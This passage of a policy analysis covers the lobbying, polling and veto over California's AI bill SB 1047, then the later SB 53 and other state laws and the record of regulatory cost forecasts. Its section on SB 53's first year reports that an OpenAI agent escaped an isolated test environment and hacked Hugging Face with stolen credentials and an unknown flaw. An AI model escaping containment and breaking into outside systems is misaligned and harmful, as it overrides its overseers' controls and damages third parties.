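By then CalChamber (2024) had passed Lofgren's criticism on to its readers. On 15 August, before the Assembly had voted on the bill, she and seven other House Democrats asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it the next day. KQED quoted her calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that she called it more harmful than helpful to California's efforts to lead in AI.

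In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged "great improvements" from that month's amendments but still opposed the bill. They argued that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator and entrench themselves. This was a more careful argument than the claim that startups would have to comply, but the effect was harder to measure, and they did not estimate it.

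Business groups then cited the politicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom on 22 August that it shared many of the concerns of Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight. A week later, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) cited Pelosi and the congressional delegation. Lofgren's letters to Wiener and to the speaker contained no cost figures, so citing them added political weight but no new evidence about cost.

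The American Prospect examined the top 20 career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. It counted $4.2 million from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in groups opposed to the bill, including donations from their employees. That was nearly half of what the three had received from those contributors. The three also represented parts of Silicon Valley and had many constituents who worked in the industry, so they had reasons to listen to it even without the donations.

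### The supporters' campaign

Supporters mostly argued about danger and trust. On the same day as Lofgren's first letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill was the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it did not require a licence or a government agency's permission to train a model. That was a fair answer to claims of heavy regulation, but not an estimate of what the duties the bill did impose would cost.

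More than 100 organisations and companies endorsed the bill, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). They included the software company Notion and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Film stars and directors signed a separate letter supporting the bill. Elon Musk announced his support on 26 August, days after discussing it with Dan Hendrycks, who had helped write the bill.

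Several researchers at leading AI companies disputed the cost claims, telling The American Prospect that companies would not change their behaviour to avoid the bill. One called the idea of an exodus "complete nonsense". These researchers had a closer view of the companies than most lobbyists did, but they spoke anonymously and may not have known where executives planned to locate future offices.

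Supporters also spent much of their effort correcting descriptions of the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the House members in *Setting the Record Straight*. On 27 September, two days before the veto, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) warned Newsom that opponents had misdescribed the safety standard, perjury, the shutdown duty and the range of developers covered. The warning was justified. Business groups had told him three weeks earlier, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability", although the enrolled text required reasonable care.

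### Polls for and against

Both camps promoted polls, and the results depended heavily on how the pollsters described the bill. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) in May. Respondents read that companies would have to test the most powerful new AI systems, add reasonable safeguards if the tests found a catastrophic danger, and answer to the Attorney General if they failed to. The description mentioned no costs or objections, and 77% supported the proposal.

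YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national poll that Economic Security Project Action commissioned in September, used nearly the same description and found 78% support. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill. The published results list only two answers, "sign it" at 80% and "reject it" at 20%, and the group put the 80% in its headline. In July, another pollster had asked Californians a similar question with a "not sure" option, and 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure.

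In the opponents' poll, by the firm Bold Decision, 28% of respondents supported the bill and 46% opposed it (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). They had first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, a very large number for a state with about 18 million jobs. The next question described SB 1047 as a law that would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and make "small startup companies" pay perhaps tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not implement "orders from state bureaucrats". It also included the claim by some people that such rules could drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state.

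The fines in the poll question were a realistic size for a covered model. The rest of the question was misleading, since very few small startups could have trained such a model, and the fines were for breaking the bill's safety duties. The question also left out those duties and the catastrophes they were meant to prevent. By the time the Chamber promoted the poll in late August, amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Chamber representative told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill's language on penalties.

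The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, gave respondents arguments from both sides. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll that offered "not sure" as an answer, included opponents' warnings of lost innovation, needless red tape, companies leaving California and harm to small and open-source developers, and supporters' warnings of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Respondents favoured the bill by 59% to 20%. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* found 65% in support and 25% opposed.

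After critics questioned its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a new one in September with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 62% support and 25% opposition. In the poll's main question, the opponents' case was about open-source AI and the concentration of power, not compliance costs or companies leaving.

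A later question in the same poll included the warning that burdensome rules would hurt startups. On that question, 48% sided with the bill's supporters and 33% with its critics, so the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15. The cost argument may have caused part of the drop, but respondents may also have been reacting to the prominent people the question named on each side, including Musk and Pelosi.

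USC's *State poll* (2024), which it ran with two California State campuses, found 56.9% in favour of the bill and 14.7% against. The poll is a useful check because none of the three universities was campaigning on the bill, though their announcement did not include the exact question.

| Poll | Sample | Costs or objections in the main question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | None | 77% | Not in the summary |
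| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Innovation, red tape, departures, small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Wording not in the announcement | 65% | 25% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on small startups, departures, lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | None | 78% | 12% |
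| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Open-source AI, concentration of power | 62% | 25% |
| USC and partners, 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | Wording not in the announcement | 56.9% | 14.7% |

An AIPI poll found the bill 40 points ahead. Four days later, Bold Decision began a poll that found it 18 points behind. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in less than a week, so most of the gap probably came from the polls' wording. Many respondents presumably formed their view of SB 1047 from the paragraph they were given. Although the polls can't show whether the costs were real, they suggest that cost arguments could turn voters against the bill if nobody told them what it was for, but usually not if they also heard the case for it.

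### The veto message

Newsom (2024) began his veto message of 29 September by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main argument concerned whether a law should select models by the cost and amount of computation behind them or by the risks they actually pose. Because SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

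His second objection was that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he objected, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was accurate in that the duties applied to the whole model, but a developer would have tested the model for critical harms, not run a separate safety programme for each harmless use.

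Newsom mentioned innovation in only a few places in his veto message. He wrote that the bill's approach risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and that he wanted to avoid "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He did not cite a dollar figure or discuss compliance costs.

| Opponents' argument | Newsom's message |
|---|---|
| Startups would face heavy burdens | No mention |
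| Companies would stop publishing open models | No mention |
| Companies, jobs and tax revenue would leave | No mention, apart from the count of leading companies |
| Penalties and liability were too harsh | Called for "severe consequences for bad actors" |
| Congress should handle the issue | Disagreed; a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| The science was too immature | Largely agreed; wanted rules based on empirical evidence |
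| Compute was a poor measure of danger | Agreed; this was his main objection |

Some reporters attributed more concern about cost to Newsom than his veto message contains. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he had noted a possible burden on the state's leading AI companies, but that point is not in the message. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) opened by reporting that he had found the bill "insufficiently broad", which contradicts its headline.

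JURIST's confusion is understandable, because Newsom complained both that the bill covered harmless uses of large models and that it missed dangerous small ones. A law can do both, but the complaints fit badly with the campaign for a veto. Opponents had spent the summer arguing that the bill would burden startups, and a law that also covered small models would have applied to many more startups. A law based on high-risk uses could also have affected thousands of ordinary businesses, as California's privacy rules did.

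Efforts to limit the bill's cost had also helped create the gap that Newsom criticised. In June Wiener dropped the similar-performance clause and added the $100 million threshold to protect startups. Both changes made it easier for a cheap but dangerous model to fall outside the bill.

### What moved the governor?

Newsom had spoken more openly about the economy before the veto. At a Salesforce conference on 17 September, he said he was concerned about a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He added that signing the wrong bills over several years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. Andreessen Horowitz had used the phrase "chilling effect" in June, but the phrase is too common to show that Newsom got the idea from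 the firm.

These remarks are the best evidence that economic arguments influenced Newsom, because he made them while still deciding. But they concern California's position in the industry, not what a developer would pay for tests and audits. He also said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, which was closer to Lofgren's complaint about evidence and to his eventual veto message.

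In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), Newsom described watching two AI experts argue over the bill backstage at the conference. He said, without naming anyone, that the decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. The newspaper also reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall.

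Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed the veto on donors and lobbyists, including Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom Andreessen Horowitz had hired. The hiring shows that the firm had access to the governor, but not what Kinney told him or whether it changed his decision. The industry did not always get its way with Newsom, who signed a law that year restricting addictive social media feeds for children despite opposition from the industry groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

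Lobbying records don't show whether cost arguments sank the bill either. Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reported that Google then spent $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly total in California. But Google was also fighting a bill that would have made technology platforms pay news outlets, and CalMatters (2024) found that the company's filing for those months listed more than 30 bills without dividing the spending between them.

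After the veto, people on each side credited the cause they had stressed all along. The investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for siding with "economic growth", according to Roll Call (2024). Lofgren praised the decision in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), saying that AI rules should rest on empirical data. The figure of 32 leading companies doesn't show what influenced Newsom either. Encina Advisors had used it against the bill, and the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used it in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for responsible AI.

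Worry about California's lead in AI was probably one of Newsom's reasons, since he said so before he decided. It is not known whether he would have signed the bill without that worry. He might still have vetoed it over the size and cost test, or he might have chosen that objection because it let him reject the bill while agreeing that safety protocols "must be adopted". An estimate of compliance costs is much less likely to have persuaded him, because the bill's opponents had never produced one.

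## Have later events tested the cost claims?

Later events have tested the cost claims about SB 1047 only in part. California's next law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, but it left out most of the duties that developers had called expensive. Low costs under SB 53 would therefore not prove that SB 1047 would have been cheap, and developers don't have to disclose their compliance costs. Better data exist for older regulations in other industries, where officials overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them, and the regulated companies' estimates were even less accurate.

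### The governor's working group

After his veto, Newsom chose three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047 in *Fortune*; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and outsiders would have ways to check those disclosures.

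The group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so the group wanted them to share some of that knowledge with lawmakers and outside experts. It also recommended incident reports, independent evaluations and broader protection for whistleblowers.

The group's advice on thresholds mattered most for cost. It cautioned against deciding which developers to regulate by company size, because a small company can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek had done. A revenue threshold could also cover large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

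Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed much of the report but used a revenue threshold anyway. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment found that several states had moved from liability towards transparency after 2024, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis from the last week of the session, called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Almost every duty differs greatly between the two bills.

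| Subject | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, with a separate fine-tuning test | Over 10^26 operations, with no minimum cost |
| Companies with the full duties | Any developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates |
| Safety plan | A protocol with required contents, in place before training | A published framework describing the company's own approach |
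| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the framework and make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Release | Barred if the model posed an unreasonable risk | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | Not required, but the company must describe how it uses outside evaluators |
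| Security | Reasonable protection before training began | A description of how the company protects unreleased weights |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Models used inside the company | Testing before most uses | Summaries of risk assessments sent to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including those of contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
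| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The revenue threshold was the most direct answer to the objection about startups. The startup in the earlier example, which raised $200 million and spent $150 million of it on compute for one model, would have had the same duties as Google under SB 1047. Under SB 53, if its revenue is below $500 million, it has to publish a short report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It also has to report serious incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines only for large frontier developers.

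In one respect, SB 53 covers more companies than SB 1047 would have. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum compute cost, so it covers a developer that spent $69 million to reach 10^26 operations, at a chip rent of $1 an hour. SB 1047 would not have. SB 53's duties are light enough that complying should cost a small developer very little.

Other changes matched requests Anthropic had made in July 2024. SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports and leaves contractors out of the whistleblower rules.

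The maximum fine for a first violation involving the earlier example's $150 million model fell from $15 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. But SB 53's fine is easier to incur, because a missing document is enough, while the main fine in SB 1047 required actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. A careless company that hurt nobody could therefore pay more under SB 53, despite its lower maximum.

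Many of these concessions came late. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, a date the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's staff wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

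Because of these differences, SB 53's costs could support opponents' claims about SB 1047 but could not refute them. If a large developer spent $2 million a year on SB 53, that would show little about SB 1047, which also required audits, a shutdown capability and security against sophisticated attackers. If the same developer spent $50 million, SB 1047's opponents would have a strong case, because most of the work would have gone into plans, assessments and reports that the older bill also required in some form.

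### The same objections to a cheaper bill

CalChamber and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wrote that the bill imposed "significant costs" on responsible developers, but gave no estimate. The only dollar amounts came from the bill itself, such as the $1 million fine that they objected a company could face for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could enforce the law.

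They also objected to the revenue threshold. Small companies can build dangerous models, they wrote, so the law should cover models based on their risk rather than their developers' size. They called this consistent with their position on SB 1047, which opponents had criticised for measuring danger by compute. But a year earlier they had also warned of high compliance costs and harm to startups. Applying all of SB 53's duties to every frontier developer would have raised costs for the companies that the threshold protected.

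Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. If that is right, the law added little cost for these companies when it took effect. Anthropic also warned that, without the law, competition could give laboratories a growing reason to cut back their safety programmes. In that case, the law's added cost would rise over time.

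The largest number in the wider debate came from a forecast about Colorado's AI law, which deals with algorithmic discrimination. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the forecast, which said the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output because of the law. The Chamber used the Colorado law in estimating what comprehensive AI rules would cost nationwide. The forecast is of very little use in estimating the cost of a law on catastrophic risk that applies to a handful of developers.

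Will Rinehart asked chatbots to estimate the cost of complying with New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Their highest answer was about $283,000 of staff time in the first year, less than 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. These answers barely count as an estimate, but nobody on either side of the debate seems to have produced a better one.

Reason reported a broader objection, that rules made in California and New York bind companies across the country. Rinehart expected any comprehensive AI law in California to become the national standard in practice, because so many AI companies are based there and the market is so large. He may well be right, but his argument weakens the forecast that companies would escape the law by moving, because a developer gains little by relocating to Texas if California's market is too valuable to give up.

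### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations, in practice only a few, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 1047 had no such wording, so Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz could disagree about whether a company could avoid the bill by moving.

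The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. California's maximum penalty also fell by 90% before enactment.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical, with one large exception: Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Advocates sought the same requirement in California and New York, but neither law includes it.

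Three similar laws provide a test of one 2024 prediction. Opponents warned of a costly patchwork of state rules, while Zvi expected states that copied SB 1047 to require mostly the same work. So far the states have copied SB 53 instead, but Zvi's reasoning has held up fairly well. KPMG (2026) suggested that the shared requirements could become a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

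Some duplication remains. RAISE requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, so a company that operates in both states needs staff who can meet it. KPMG also warned that the federal government might challenge or override some state AI laws. A company could then have paid to comply with rules that no longer applied, a cost caused by the conflict between governments rather than by any one state's requirements.

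OpenAI endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". It had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing in part that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. Its new position is some evidence that it finds these laws affordable, including the Illinois audit requirement. The endorsement is weaker evidence about what SB 1047 would have cost, because a company may accept a mild state law in the hope of avoiding a strict one.

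### SB 53's first year

California has not yet published figures on how SB 53 is working. The state's emergency services office must report on safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblowers from the same date. Both reports will combine the cases and leave out names, and neither has to include what companies spent.

The frameworks companies publish don't have to include spending either. They describe how a company tests its models, secures its weights, responds to incidents and decides whether to release a model. They show which tasks a developer performs, but not how many people perform them or how many of those tasks the developer added because of the law.

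*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It urges California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems and to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents. It also treats as an open question how detailed the frameworks must be. The answer will affect the cost of compliance, since a two-page summary takes far less work than a document detailed enough for an outsider to check the company's tests.

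The American Enterprise Institute, which had published Rinehart's high cost estimates for other AI rules, also published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That supports choosing SB 53's disclosure duties over SB 1047's more demanding ones, but it is a judgement about how to regulate, not a measurement of cost.

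SB 53's cheaper design sacrificed some mandatory reporting, as the first major incident showed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report.

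This is because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts deception by a model even without injury, but only if the model uses it against its own developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Amendments in September 2025 had limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face hack might have met that test, though OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company was far from a catastrophe. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

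Narrowing the definition probably saved OpenAI very little in this case. The company published detailed technical reports on the incident anyway, so a short report to the state would have added little work. A narrow definition saves companies more by leaving them fewer borderline events to investigate and consult lawyers about.

The legal consequences came instead from Attorney General Rob Bonta, who opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

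Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a long-established legal claim that does not depend on any AI statute. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

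The Attorney General's suit supports Wiener's 2024 argument that developers already faced serious liability without SB 1047. Opponents had worried that the bill would let the Attorney General seek injunctions before a catastrophe, and he is now seeking one under older law. The suit shows that developers can face such cases, but no court has ruled on the claim. If the state wins, the profits at stake could far exceed SB 53's $1 million fine.

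Nobody has shown that SB 53 caused a developer to leave California or withhold an open-weight model from the public. That counts only slightly against the 2024 predictions that SB 1047 would have these effects. SB 53 doesn't require developers to take reasonable care over other people's copies of a model or bar them from releasing a dangerous model, so it gave them little reason to leave or withhold models. Developers also change their release plans for commercial reasons, which an outsider would have trouble distinguishing from the effect of a law.

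### Audits and shutdown return

Newsom had until 30 September to act on the bills that the legislature passed in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Two that became law, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditing. His executive order N-9-26 also reopened discussion of independent audits and of how to shut down a dangerous model. SB 53, then in its first year, had dropped duties on both.

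The saving from SB 53 may therefore not last, because a developer that spent nothing on audits in 2026 may have to buy them later, in California or under the Illinois law. If those audits resemble the ones SB 1047 would have required, their price will be the first real test of Zvi's 2024 expectation that an audit would cost less than $500,000.

Even that test won't show exactly what audits would have cost under SB 1047 in 2026. Auditors in 2027 will have more experience and better methods, which should lower the price, but more capable models could raise it. Boone reported that OpenAI's own research had found models becoming harder to supervise as they improved, which probably makes them harder to audit too.

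### How accurate are cost forecasts?

Economists have compared the predicted and actual costs of regulations since at least 1980, mostly for pollution and workplace safety. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules that had both a government agency's published cost forecast and a later estimate of the actual cost. The agencies had overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

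*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier draft covering 25 rules, counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's own margin of error or within 25% of the forecast. It left out forecasts by industry because companies fighting a rule have a reason to exaggerate.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011), a paper by an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), collected the results of other reviews, including one by Hart Hodges that focused on industry's forecasts, one by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and a British one by MacLeod and colleagues.

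| Review | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges, 1997 | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Government agencies | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | US federal agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 | British regulators | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Industry forecasts have the worst record. In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the forecast was more than double the later cost. Government forecasts were split more evenly between too high and too low, especially in the OMB review. That review took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

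Companies often found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Equipment for cleaning the smoke removed about 95% of the sulphur instead of the expected 80% to 85%, and some power stations found they could burn much more low-sulphur coal in old boilers.

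The rule did not cause all of that fall. Railway deregulation and other changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway, which the forecasters missed. Their baseline was wrong, and the difficulty of setting a baseline also makes SB 1047's incremental cost hard to estimate.

A low final cost can also mean that companies did not comply. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, industry spent far less than officials had predicted, mainly because many companies had not fully met the standard. Harrington and colleagues note that the public then pays less but also receives less benefit. A low figure for SB 53 would need the same check, since a company could save money by writing a vague framework that required little of it.

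Some forecasts were too low. Officials underestimated the cost of banning the pesticide aldicarb and of a safety rule for the powered platforms that workers use on the outside of buildings. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. For some hazardous waste rules, the EPA left common items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its forecasts because it was unsure whether the rules covered them. They did, and exempting them later saved an estimated $200 million. SB 1047 raised a similar worry, that its wording would cover more models or companies than its drafters intended.

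Officials may also estimate the cost of one version of a rule and then adopt a different one. Another study of twelve rules found that all of them changed during drafting in ways that reduced their cost. Harrington and colleagues suspected that agencies often failed to update their forecasts to reflect such changes. Opponents of SB 1047 similarly kept describing the July text after the August amendments.

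Simpson doubted that any of this proved a bias in official forecasts. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $6 million and a 20% chance of costing $26 million. The average is $10 million, which is the right forecast for someone who wants to be correct on average, but it will be too high four times out of five. Someone who counted only how often such forecasts were too high would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had exaggerated.

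He tested 18 pairs of forecasts and later costs for bias and could not show any, though with so few cases he could have missed a real bias. He concluded more firmly that the forecasts were often far too high or far too low. Good data seem to help. Dutch forecasts for eight environmental rules came to a little over €12 billion, only 13% above the later estimate, and the researchers who reported this credited the country's unusually good statistics.

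These studies give some reason to be suspicious of an industry's forecast of its own compliance costs, but they can't settle the argument over SB 1047. The bill's opponents did not publish a compliance forecast that anyone could adjust using their findings. The studies also leave out most indirect costs. Agencies did not normally count discouraged investment or slower innovation, the losses that Andreessen Horowitz and Meta stressed most. Harrington and colleagues cite economic models in which environmental regulation as a whole costs society 30% to 50% more in the long run than companies spend on it directly, but there is no particular reason to expect the same percentage for AI.

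### Europe's €31 billion

The closest precedent in AI policy is the dispute over the cost of the European Union's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the proposal, predicted that the act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

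CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped prepare the European Commission's cost study, replied that critics were misusing the study's figures. The study had found that compliance could raise the cost of an AI system by up to about 17%. But that figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements.

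The two corrections greatly reduce the estimate. Suppose companies spend €100 million on AI systems. Adding 17% to all of it gives a compliance cost of €17 million. If only 10% of the spending is on high-risk systems, the cost falls to €1.7 million. If companies also do half of the required work already, the added cost is about €850,000, one-twentieth of the first figure.

Americans also argued in 2024 about how many developers SB 1047 would cover and how much of the required work those developers were already doing. But the Europeans had a published estimate, so CEPS could identify the assumptions it rejected. Both sides were still comparing forecasts, so although CEPS showed that €31 billion was probably much too high, it did not show what European companies would eventually pay.
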